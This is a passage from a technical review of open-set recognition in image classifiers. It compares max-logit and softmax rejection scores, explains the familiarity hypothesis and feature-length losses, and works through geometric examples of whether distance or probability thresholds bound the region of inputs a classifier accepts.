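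Fixing the geometry also reduced accuracy on known classes when there were many of them. With 80 CIFAR-100 classes in eight dimensions, a simplex is impossible, and the balanced fixed prototypes classified only 35% of known images correctly, compared with 61% for both learned prototypes and cross-entropy. Sharma and Mourya present the geometry as a tool for analysis and training, and don't claim that $U$ is the best detector. They note that they tested only one architecture and one feature dimension on real images, and that larger networks or feature spaces might change the ranking.

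## The case for a strong classifier and its largest logit

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether the task needs anything beyond a good ordinary classifier. They argue that training such a classifier better could have produced many of the gains that researchers had credited to specialised methods. Five years later, Sharma and Mourya found that cross-entropy networks usually rejected unknown classes better than prototype networks did.

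Vaze and colleagues found that stronger classifiers tend to reject unknown classes better. They note that one might expect the opposite, because a stronger classifier could overfit to its training classes. A similar objection is made to compact prototypes.

### Accuracy and AUROC rise together

Vaze and colleagues first trained three systems on the standard splits, using the small network from Neal and colleagues' benchmark. The systems were a softmax threshold and two versions of adversarial reciprocal points, one with generated images and one without. For each system and dataset, they averaged AUROC and accuracy on the known classes over five splits. The Pearson correlation between the two measures was 0.95, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line.

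That figure combines results from different datasets. Digits are easier to classify than TinyImageNet photographs and easier to separate from unknown classes, so the correlation could be high even if accuracy made no difference within any one dataset. The trend was also less clear at very high accuracies.

A second test avoids the first problem because every network faced the same classes. Vaze and colleagues tested networks from several families, all trained to classify the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories, on two sets of 1,000 unknown categories from the wider ImageNet database. The "easy" set was far from the known categories in ImageNet's tree of concepts, and the "hard" set was close to them. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Among networks of a single family, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 on both. One vision transformer departed from the trend,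 but it had seen some of the supposedly unknown categories in earlier training.

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would produce a perfectly calibrated network, whose probabilities match how often its labels are right. If more accurate networks are closer to perfect calibration, their low probabilities should more reliably indicate a mistake.

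This argument has the same gap as Chow's optimal rejection rule, because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes.

### A better-trained baseline

The softmax results that most papers quoted came from Neal and colleagues, including the AUROC of 0.577 on TinyImageNet. According to Vaze and colleagues, the public code shows that those networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. With 100 passes, the same kind of network reached 0.689. They then improved its training step by step:

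| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, score is the MSP | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| Same training, score is the largest logit | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes and a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random alterations of the training images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes, with a gradual start | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

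Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across these steps, but the AUROC gain per point of accuracy varied widely. Moving from 100 to 200 passes with the new schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 0.052. *Label smoothing*, which trains a network to be less than fully certain of the correct class, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 0.046. It probably helped rejection in some way other than through accuracy.

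The next table compares the new baseline, using a single network, with the best specialised methods. OpenHybrid estimates how common a feature vector is among the training data and rejects rare ones. "Retrained" marks methods to which Vaze and colleagues applied their improved training.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, published | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
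| OpenHybrid, published | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| Adversarial reciprocal points, published | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| Adversarial reciprocal points, retrained | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |
| MSP, retrained | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Largest logit, retrained | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

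The largest logit beat the best published results on four of the six benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from training, which raised the average AUROC of the MSP by 0.139. Switching to the largest logit added another 0.017. Retraining also helped adversarial reciprocal points, and their average AUROC then differed from the largest logit's by only 0.0003. On TinyImageNet, the reciprocal-point method took three times as long to train.

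OpenHybrid kept the best result on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance in their own setting, probably because the original used more than ten times as many training passes and much larger batches. The comparison with reciprocal points is therefore more informative. It undermines the claim that specialised training produced the large gains over softmax, at least on these small benchmarks.

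### Why the largest logit can beat the largest probability

The *max-logit score* (MLS) of an input is simply

$$s(x) = \max_c z_c(x)$$

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) had already proposed using the largest logit for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because large classification problems contain many similar classes. A classifier may divide the softmax probability for a clear photograph of a dog among several breeds, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low, but the largest logit can still be high.

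Leaving aside the constant that many networks add to each logit, the geometry of the last layer explains the difference. If $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$ and $\theta_c$ is the angle between it and the feature vector $\varphi$, then

$$z_c = w_c \cdot \varphi = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert \varphi \rVert \cos\theta_c$$

The logit is high when the feature vector is long and points in the direction of the class. Suppose a network knows dogs, wolves and frogs, and every weight vector has length 1. A husky, which belongs to the dog class, resembles a wolf:

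| Photograph | Feature length | Cosines with dog, wolf, frog | Logits | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (known) | 8 | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 5.6, 5.6, 0 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Raccoon (unknown) | 4 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 3.6, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 3.6 |

The MSP ranks the raccoon above the husky, while the MLS ranks them correctly. Softmax retains some information about feature length, because a longer vector widens the gaps between logits. But when two classes tie for the largest logit, the MSP cannot exceed one half, however long the vector is.

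On CIFAR-10, where few classes overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost the same average AUROC for the MSP (0.901) and the MLS (0.902). For a network trained on Places365, which covers 365 types of scene, switching from the MSP to the MLS raised the average from 0.760 to 0.858, but much of that gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 on photographs of 69 other types of scene, the test set closest to an open-set problem.

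The MLS can also do worse than the MSP when the measure counts misclassified known inputs. In the 100-pass network on TinyImageNet, switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC slightly but lowered the area under the OSCR curve from 0.514 to 0.507, probably because the MSP tends to reject misclassified inputs first. A low MSP often indicates a close call between known classes, as with the husky, which the network might well have labelled "wolf".

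Since softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, cross-entropy training does not by itself fix the value of the largest logit. In practice, networks usually start with weights near zero and are trained with a penalty on large weights. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports that in one network trained this way, the weights on each feature summed to almost zero across the classes. This makes the largest logit more meaningful than the loss alone would guarantee. However, the region accepted by a threshold on the largest logit is still unbounded, because lengthening a feature vector that points in the direction of a class always raises that class's logit.

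### Why unknown inputs have shorter features

The MLS works well only if unknown inputs produce feature vectors that are shorter or point less clearly towards a class. Dhamija and colleagues saw shorter vectors for unknown inputs in a network for handwritten digits. Vaze and colleagues tracked the lengths during training on six CIFAR-10 classes. Known and unknown images started with feature vectors of similar length, but those of the known classes grew much longer.

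Cross-entropy encourages this growth. Once the dog logit is the highest for an image of a dog, a longer feature vector widens the gap and lowers the loss further. But if the network confuses a hard image of a dog with a frog, a longer vector raises the loss, so training tends to shorten it. Vaze and colleagues suggest that unknown images get short vectors, as hard ones do, and that more accurate networks push clear examples farther out while keeping uncertain ones near the origin. This would link accuracy to rejection more directly than calibration does. Vector length alone worked very well as a rejection score in their CIFAR-10 test.

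The same effect can be a problem if feature length varies for reasons unrelated to novelty. *GHOST*, a later method by Boult and colleagues, normalises the logits to reduce the influence of feature length. It also models the features of each class separately, because open-set performance can differ greatly between classes.

### Missing familiar features

A trained network has features that respond to patterns such as fur or a beak. Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis* is that an unknown object's largest logit is low mainly because the object lacks familiar features, not because the network detects anything new about it. A raccoon would get a low dog logit because it activates fewer dog features than a dog does, and its black mask would have almost no effect.

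The counts of active features fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, compared with about six for images of unknown classes.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes from PASCAL, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined, and added training images from ImageNet. To find out which features respond to the object and which to the background, they blurred only the object in each photograph. They called a feature a *presence* feature if blurring the object weakened it and an *absence* feature if blurring strengthened it. They then measured how each type contributed to the low logits of 857 photographs from seven unknown classes.

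Presence features can have positive or negative weights. If the network detected a raccoon's mask and used it as evidence against "dog", the mask would be a presence feature with a negative weight. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, such features lowered the logit by only 0.13 compared with a typical known image, while missing features with positive weights lowered it by 6.23. Across all the unknown photographs, presence features with positive weights accounted for virtually all the variation in the score.

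Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **The largest logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, which measures how far a feature vector lies from each class mean after adjusting for the spread of the features. Unlike a logit, it does not select the features that matter for a particular class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.883 for the largest logit and 0.597 for the distance.
- **Hiding a known object should make it look unknown.** When they blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance.
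- **Training on additional classes should help.** With ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown, they added the other 80 classes to training but ignored their logits when rejecting. AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

The blurring test supports the hypothesis most directly. The third result has another possible explanation. The 80 additional classes are in effect known unknowns, and including them trains the network to give low dog logits to many non-dogs, which could improve rejection even without richer features.

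The hypothesis also predicts that the system will accept a photograph of a dog beside a raccoon and miss the raccoon, because the photograph contains all the familiar dog features. Deliberate changes to an image can also add familiar features, and Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that such changes easily raise the largest logit.

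### Training known unknowns towards short features

If short feature vectors indicate unknown inputs, training can exaggerate the difference. Dhamija and colleagues had already done this in 2018 with two losses that use known unknowns. An extra "background" output forces all known unknowns into one region of feature space, whatever they look like. The *entropic open-set loss* instead trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all $C$ known classes:

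$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown} \end{cases}$$

If the raccoon were a known unknown, its original logits of 4, 1 and 0 would give a loss of 2.40. Equal logits would give the minimum loss, $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

Dhamija and colleagues prove that, if the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of length zero makes every logit zero and minimises the loss for a known unknown. The proof does not rule out other minima, though. A long feature vector at right angles to every class's weight vector also has logits of zero, and a small change in its direction could make one class much more probable.

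The *objectosphere loss* therefore controls length directly:

$$J_O(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert \varphi(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class} \\ \lVert \varphi(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown} \end{cases}$$

The objectosphere loss penalises known inputs whose feature vectors are shorter than a chosen length $\xi$, and pulls the feature vectors of known unknowns towards zero. With $\xi = 10$, a dog image whose feature vector has length 7 adds $9\lambda$ to the loss, and one whose vector has length 12 adds nothing. A known unknown whose vector has length 7 adds $49\lambda$.

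The main illustration used digits as the known classes, letters as the known unknowns, and Devanagari characters as the unknown classes. With a background output, most Devanagari characters fell into the background region, but many still overlapped with digits, some far from the origin and with high probabilities. The entropic loss shortened the feature vectors of unknown inputs but left a modest overlap in length with those of known inputs, which the objectosphere loss reduced further.

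The advantage was less consistent in a larger network, a ResNet-18. At very low false positive rates, a background output did better than these losses, except for a version of objectosphere that also used feature length in its score. How well the losses work also depends on the choice of known unknowns, as the earlier experiment with letters and colour photographs showed.

### Harder unknown classes

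The standard splits can make rejection too easy and the meaning of "new class" unclear. A CIFAR+10 test might train a network on four kinds of vehicle and use bees and babies as unknowns, so the network could succeed by responding to colours or textures. Vaze and colleagues also imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle belongs to an unknown class if the labels mean breeds, but to a known one if they mean dogs and cats.

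Their *Semantic Shift Benchmark* uses three collections in which every class is a variant of one kind of thing, together with the two ImageNet sets:

- **Birds:** 100 known and 100 unknown species from the CUB collection. An unknown species is harder if it shares more of 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill, with its most similar known species.
- **Cars:** 98 known and 98 unknown models from Stanford Cars. The hardest unknowns differ from a known car only in the year.
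- **Aircraft:** 50 known and 50 unknown variants from FGVC-Aircraft. Easy unknowns come from manufacturers with no known aircraft, while the hardest belong to the same family as a known variant.
- **ImageNet:** the easy and hard sets from the correlation test. The ranking adds up an unknown category's distances to all the known ones, so a close relative of a single known category could still count as easy.

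For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues started from a network that had learned from scene photographs without labels. Starting from an ImageNet classifier would have exposed the network to some of the unknown classes. They compared the largest logit with adversarial reciprocal points, this time without generated images because these made training too expensive:

| AUROC, easy / hard | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
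|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.787 / 0.728 |
| Adversarial reciprocal points | 0.835 / 0.755 | 0.870 / 0.777 | 0.793 / 0.740 |

On cars, reciprocal points had a slightly larger area under the OSCR curve than the largest logit. Vaze and colleagues call the overall difference negligible, but on birds the largest logit led by 0.048 on the easy unknowns and 0.038 on the hard ones. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on birds, 86.2% and 85.9%, so accuracy cannot explain the gap.

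The benchmark results also confirm that the similarity of unknown classes to known ones matters more than the number of unknown classes. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet set lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.006.

### Does accuracy itself improve rejection?

A change in training can alter accuracy, feature length and the network's confidence at the same time, so a correlation across networks cannot show which of these improved rejection. The results for label smoothing and for birds suggest that accuracy is not the only cause.

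Rejection can even improve while accuracy falls. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) introduces a training loss for recognising computer attacks that produced a much higher open-set AUC than any baseline, although its F-measure on the known classes was 0.853, compared with 0.862 for OpenMax. Higher accuracy did not drive this improvement, though the drop in accuracy was small and the data were network traffic, not images.

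In biometrics, the known classes are enrolled people and the unknown classes are strangers. Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, tried to recognise 21 people from hand measurements, treating each person in turn as the stranger. Two neural networks identified enrolled people with about 95% accuracy, but each had an AUC of only 0.81 for rejecting the stranger. The researchers cite Su and colleagues' argument that strong biometric classifiers are not necessarily good at rejecting strangers, because ordinary training does not optimise for it.

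Their best model, an ensemble of decision trees, had both the highest accuracy (99.5%) and the highest AUC (0.957), which seems to support the opposite view. But Moharrer and colleagues describe training each model on the enrolled people and then testing it on the complete dataset, which would include the training recordings. Decision trees can nearly memorise such recordings, which would inflate both figures. The study is therefore weak evidence for either side, though it does show that a model with 95% accuracy can be mediocre at rejection.

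Large pretrained networks are another test, because they can be much more accurate than the networks of 2021. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) replaced a ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, on the aircraft benchmark. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among unknown aircraft with a top probability of at least 0.9, the share it accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

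These figures come from a single threshold for each network, so they do not show that DINOv2 separates known from unknown aircraft less well. The ResNet-50 system's threshold may have been much stricter, since it accepted and correctly labelled so few known aircraft. The measure also does not account for how many unknown aircraft reach a probability of 0.9. It would be fairer to compare the networks by AUROC, or by their false positive rates when both accept the same share of known aircraft.

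The result still points to a danger that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap": a network tends to confuse very similar unknown classes with known ones at high confidence. If a new aircraft variant has nearly all the features of a known one, the familiarity hypothesis predicts that it will get a high logit. To address this, Chen, Xiao and Fang check whether an input is close enough to the training examples of its predicted class and fits the overall pattern of known features. Their method accepted only 7.1% of the high-confidence unknown aircraft, but it rejected 69.8% of the known ones.

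Other recent results favour stronger classifiers. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a network that recognised known seizure types with 55% to 74% accuracy had an average AUROC of just 0.551 with the MSP. The study attributes the limits of every rejection score to the classifier's moderate accuracy, although it does not test a better classifier. *Open Horizons* (2025) compares three pretrained networks without retraining them. The MSP's AUROC was 0.60 for a ResNet-50, 0.66 for a ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.84 for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

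CLIP's advantage may come partly from its training data, which, much like that of the vision transformer in the 2021 study, probably included many classes that the test treats as unknown. Those classes are unknown only in the sense that they are missing from the classifier's list of labels. The result therefore supports using broadly trained features but does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

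## What the risk bound does and does not guarantee

One theoretical objection to thresholding the softmax probability remains even if accuracy improves. In their OpenMax paper, Bendale and Boult argue that raising the highest logit always raises its probability, so the threshold accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Distance rules are meant to prevent this, but a two-dimensional example shows that only some do.

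### Three rules in the plane

Suppose a network has two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and knows two classes, dog and frog. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for frog, so the dog logit is $\varphi_1$ and the frog logit is $\varphi_2$. The dog prototype is at (3, 0) and the frog prototype is at (0, 3). One system accepts an input if its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is at least 0.9, another if its largest logit is at least 2, and a third if it is within distance 1 of a prototype.

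| Feature vector | MSP | Largest logit | Distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.95, accept | 3, accept | 0, accept |
| (0.5, −3) | 0.97, accept | 0.5, reject | 3.9, reject |
| (3, 3) | 0.50, reject | 3, accept | 3, reject |
| (1000, 0) | 1.00, accept | 1000, accept | 997, reject |

The three systems agree only on (3, 0), the dog prototype. At (0.5, −3), the evidence for a dog is weak, but the MSP is high because the evidence for a frog is even weaker. At (3, 3), the logits tie, which lowers the MSP but not the largest logit. Only the distance rule rejects (1000, 0).

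With two classes, the MSP depends only on the difference between the logits. It reaches 0.9 when

$$|\varphi_1 - \varphi_2| \ge \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

The MSP rule therefore rejects a diagonal strip about 3.1 wide and accepts the half-planes on either side. The logit rule accepts every point where $\varphi_1 \ge 2$ or $\varphi_2 \ge 2$, which is the whole plane except one quadrant. The distance rule accepts two discs of radius 1.

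Within a disc of radius 100 around the origin, the MSP rule accepts 98% of the area, the logit rule 74% and the distance rule 0.02%. As the disc grows, these shares approach 100%, 75% and 0%.

With more classes, the region that the MSP rule accepts has a more complicated shape, but it is still unbounded as long as no two classes have the same weight vector. In some direction, one class's logit grows faster than all the others, and moving far enough in that direction brings the MSP as close to 1 as desired. Bendale and Boult's objection to softmax is therefore correct for ordinary linear logits, and it also applies to the largest logit.

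### Distance rules without a bound

Replacing the weights with prototypes does not by itself limit the accepted region. Suppose the network applies softmax to the negative squared distances, as convolutional prototype learning does. The probability then depends on the gap between the two squared distances. If $m_d$ and $m_f$ are the dog and frog prototypes, the gap is

$$\lVert \varphi - m_f \rVert^2 - \lVert \varphi - m_d \rVert^2 = 2(m_d - m_f)\cdot\varphi + \lVert m_f \rVert^2 - \lVert m_d \rVert^2$$

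The term $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ cancels, which leaves a linear function of the features. In the example, the gap is $6(\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)$. A probability threshold of 0.9 therefore accepts two half-planes again, and the rule classifies (1000, 0) as a dog with near certainty. If we first divide the squared distances by 6, the rule accepts exactly the same points as the MSP rule on the linear logits.

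Taking the square root does not solve the problem either. The point (1000, 0) is 997 units from the dog prototype and about 1,000 from the frog prototype. Softmax over these distances gives dog a probability of 0.95.

Wang, Liao and Gan (2023), in *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning*, describe a system that identifies radio transmitters by small quirks in their signals. It rejects a signal if the gap between its two smallest squared distances to the prototypes is below a threshold. They argue that if the clusters around the prototypes shrank to single points, prototype learning could detect any unknown class, because unknown inputs would not land exactly on those points.

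That argument is plausible for a threshold on distance but fails for one on the gap. At the dog prototype in the example, the gap is 18. Even the strictest threshold that accepts the prototype accepts the whole half-plane $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2 \ge 3$.

The unbounded rule still worked well in a test with ten known Wi-Fi devices and eight unknown ones. With accuracy on the known devices at about 90%, it rejected 90% of the unknown signals, compared with 77% for adversarial reciprocal points and 67% for OpenMax. These are the best results from ten trials on a single set of devices, but they show that an infinite accepted region can contain few of the unknown inputs in a test.

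A distance threshold does not bound the accepted region when the distance is measured from a prototype of the unknowns. In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) train a network to separate the known classes from known unknowns, then average the features of the known unknowns into a single "unknown" prototype. The method accepts an input if it lies farther than a threshold from this prototype. They describe the training as an indirect way to bound the open space and manage its risk. But the rule accepts everything outside a ball around the prototype, so the accepted region is infinite.

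The method reached an AUROC of 0.975 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.748 for the largest logit. But it had also trained on half of the classes designated as unknown, so the comparison is weak evidence about the geometry.

A threshold on the largest logit can be bounded if the logits are themselves negative distances. In that case, accepting a largest logit of at least −1 means accepting points within 1 unit of a prototype, which gives the two discs from the example. To see where the bound comes from, expand half the squared distance:

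$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \varphi - m_c \rVert^2 = m_c\cdot\varphi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_c \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \varphi \rVert^2$$

The first two terms on the right form an ordinary linear logit with a constant. Only the last term makes the score fall in every direction, and softmax removes it because it is the same for every class. Whether the accepted region is bounded therefore depends on how the output layer computes its scores and whether a later step cancels that term, not on the score's name or whether the method is called "distance-based".

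### ReLU networks far from the data

The point (1000, 0) is a feature vector, and perhaps no input produces it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) therefore studies the input space. Its theorem covers networks built from linear layers and the *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

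As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. For example, if the dog logit there is $0.2\alpha + 1$ and the frog logit is $0.1\alpha + 5$, frog has probability 0.95 at $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 100$, the logits are 21 and 15, so dog has probability 0.998, and this probability tends to 1 as $\alpha$ increases further.

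Hein and colleagues prove that some class's probability tends to 1 in this way for almost every starting input. The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with identical linear parts within any region, which is a weak condition for a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, does not prevent this, because the gap between them still grows without limit.

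The theorem does not determine what happens to the largest logit. If the two logits were $-0.1\alpha$ and $-0.2\alpha$, the probability of dog would still tend to 1, but the largest logit would keep falling and a threshold on it would eventually reject the input. If any logit rises along the ray, the threshold eventually accepts the input.

Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite result for a *radial basis function* (RBF) network, whose logits are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples, much like the scores of a radial SVM. Suppose there are $K$ classes, similarity fades as $e^{-\gamma \times \text{squared distance}}$, and $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. All the class probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

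$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this distance is 2.2. Beyond it, both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so an MSP threshold of 0.9 rejects everything there. Thresholding the MSP can therefore also give a bounded accepted region.

### Adding a bound to a ReLU network

Later work obtained a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding a component that takes over far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine the classifier with two density models, one for the known data and one for a large collection of background images. Each model is a mixture of Gaussians. If $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are the two densities, and the model treats known and background inputs as equally common, the probability of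 class $y$ among $M$ classes becomes

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the ordinary softmax output. Where the known data are dense, the formula mostly keeps that output. Where the background density dominates, it gives every class a probability near $1/M$.

The guarantee requires every background Gaussian to be wider than every Gaussian for the known data. For example, if a known-data Gaussian of width 1 and a background Gaussian of width 2 have the same centre on a line, the background density at a distance of 6 is about 365,000 times the known density. If there are two classes and the network gives dog a probability of 0.999 everywhere, the combined model lowers it to 0.83 at the centre and to 0.50 at a distance of 6. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which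 no class's probability exceeds $1/M$ by more than a chosen fraction.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class instead of a density model. Its logit grows with the squares of the features:

$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

The other logits grow only linearly, so the extra class's logit eventually exceeds them. In the dog and frog example, with both weights equal to 0.1 and $b = -2$, the dog logit exceeds the extra logit only inside a disc of radius 6.7 around (5, 0). The extra class in effect restores the $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ term that softmax cancels.

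Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class's probability can tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class is the most probable one far enough along almost every ray. Their second theorem assumes that no two features grow at the same rate, which excludes any case where two features stay constant. The proof only requires that at least one feature keeps growing.

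With the extra class, the classifier in the example rejects (1000, 0) but still accepts (0.5, −3) and (3, 3). The theorem concerns inputs far from all the training data. To reject unknown classes that resemble known ones, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a collection of background images, as earlier methods did with known unknowns.

### Finite volume can come for free

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. All possible images therefore fit in a box of finite volume, so any rule accepts a finite volume, as in the earlier argument about bounded features.

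Bendale and Boult concede that one might in theory call a network's activations bounded, but reply that fooling images are convincing evidence that softmax cannot manage open-space risk. Their evidence is good, but it shifts the argument from the volume of the accepted region to the inputs it contains. If softmax can fail inside a bounded space, then finite volume is not enough.

Meinke and Hein show that detectors can fail inside the bounded region. They started from images of pure noise and, around each one, defined a ball in which their own model provably gives no class more than 1.1 times the uniform probability. They then searched those balls for images that other detectors would accept. For every other method they tested, on at least one dataset, they found an image that looked like noise but scored as more familiar than the median image from the known classes.

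Feature spaces can be bounded as well. Many networks rescale every feature vector to length 1, which moves both (3, 0) and (1000, 0) to (1, 0), so the distance rule gives them the same score. If the rescaled prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a distance threshold of 1 accepts all directions within 60 degrees of either prototype, which is 58% of the circle. Distance and the largest logit also rank all inputs on this circle identically, because the squared distance to a prototype is 2 minus twice the corresponding logit.

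*Layer normalisation*, which rescales each input's own activations, has a similar effect. Rashid and colleagues point out that it keeps the logits bounded and so prevents the probability from tending to 1. *Batch normalisation* keeps the logits bounded for training data but not necessarily for distant inputs. Even with bounded logits, confidence can be extremely high. For example, logits of 10 and 0 give a probability of 0.99995.

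### Volume and the chance of a mistake

A bound limits the size of the accepted region. The false positive rate depends on how often unknown inputs land there:

$$\text{FPR} = \int_{\text{accepted region}} p_{\text{unknown}}(\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

Suppose four dogs have features at (2, 0), (8, 0), (5, 4) and (5, −4). Their mean is (5, 0), and a distance rule needs a radius of 4 to accept them all. A logit threshold of 2 also accepts them all. If the raccoons land near (1.5, 0), the distance rule accepts them, because they are about 3.5 units from the mean, while the logit rule rejects them. The distance rule then has an FPR of 100% even though its accepted region is bounded, and the logit rule has an FPR of zero even though its accepted region is infinite.

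If the raccoons instead land near (20, 0), the results are reversed. The accepted regions have the same volumes in both cases, so we cannot use volume to decide which rule is better. Researchers have observed that trained networks produce short feature vectors for unknown inputs. This favours the logit rule, but it does not follow from any bound.

The FPR is at most the volume of the accepted region times the greatest density that unknown inputs have anywhere in it. Nobody knows this density for classes that have not appeared yet, so the volume alone does not limit the FPR. Sharma and Mourya could bound the FPR of their simplex method only by assuming that the directions of unknown inputs are nearly uniform.

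A bound still protects against inputs whose features are unlike any from the training data, because a true distance threshold rejects them however confident the classifier is. Fooling images show that such inputs exist. The bound does not guarantee rejection of an ordinary photograph from an unknown class, such as a raccoon, because its features may be close to those of a known class.

### What lies behind a ball of features

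A small ball in feature space can correspond to an unbounded set of inputs. Suppose an input has two numbers and the network keeps only the first as its feature. A dog prototype at 3 with a radius of 1 then accepts an infinite slab of inputs, those whose first number is between 2 and 4, including (3, 0), (3, 1000) and (3, 1,000,000).

In Bendale and Boult's 2015 theorem, the volume of open space is finite only because open space is restricted to the inside of an outer ball. The classifier can still accept inputs outside that ball.

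ReLU networks can discard information in a similar way without an explicit projection. The feature $\max(0,\, 5 - x)$ is zero for every $x$ above 5. If the dog prototype is near zero on that feature, all of those inputs may map into one small ball around the prototype. A distance threshold in feature space therefore guarantees rejection of inputs whose features are far from the prototypes, but not of all inputs that are far away in input space.

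The discarded information can also matter for inputs much closer to the data. For example, a network trained for compact clusters may discard the markings that distinguish a raccoon from a dog. This failure, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features, is called *feature collapse*. It affects every score computed from the features, including distance, the MSP, and the largest logit.

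Bendale and Boult still have a good reason to measure risk in feature space. Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing. Meinke and Hein also note this when they replace Euclidean distance with one adapted to the data. An extreme case is an *adversarial image*, one altered slightly to fool a classifier. It can be almost identical to a photograph of a hammerhead shark in pixel space, yet the network labels it a scuba diver. Bendale and Boult looked for a layer of the network in which such an image lies far from real scuba divers, and OpenMax rejected their example. They also point out that earlier work on open-space risk mostly used image features instead of raw pixels.

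They therefore claim a bound only in the space of activation vectors, and even there the theorem needs the condition on positive logits given earlier. They acknowledge that OpenMax would miss an alteration that turns a hammerhead into a closely related class, such as a great white shark, because the two have similar activation patterns. For more distant classes, they argue that an attacker would have to raise the target class's score while keeping the scores of the 999 other classes in the right proportions.

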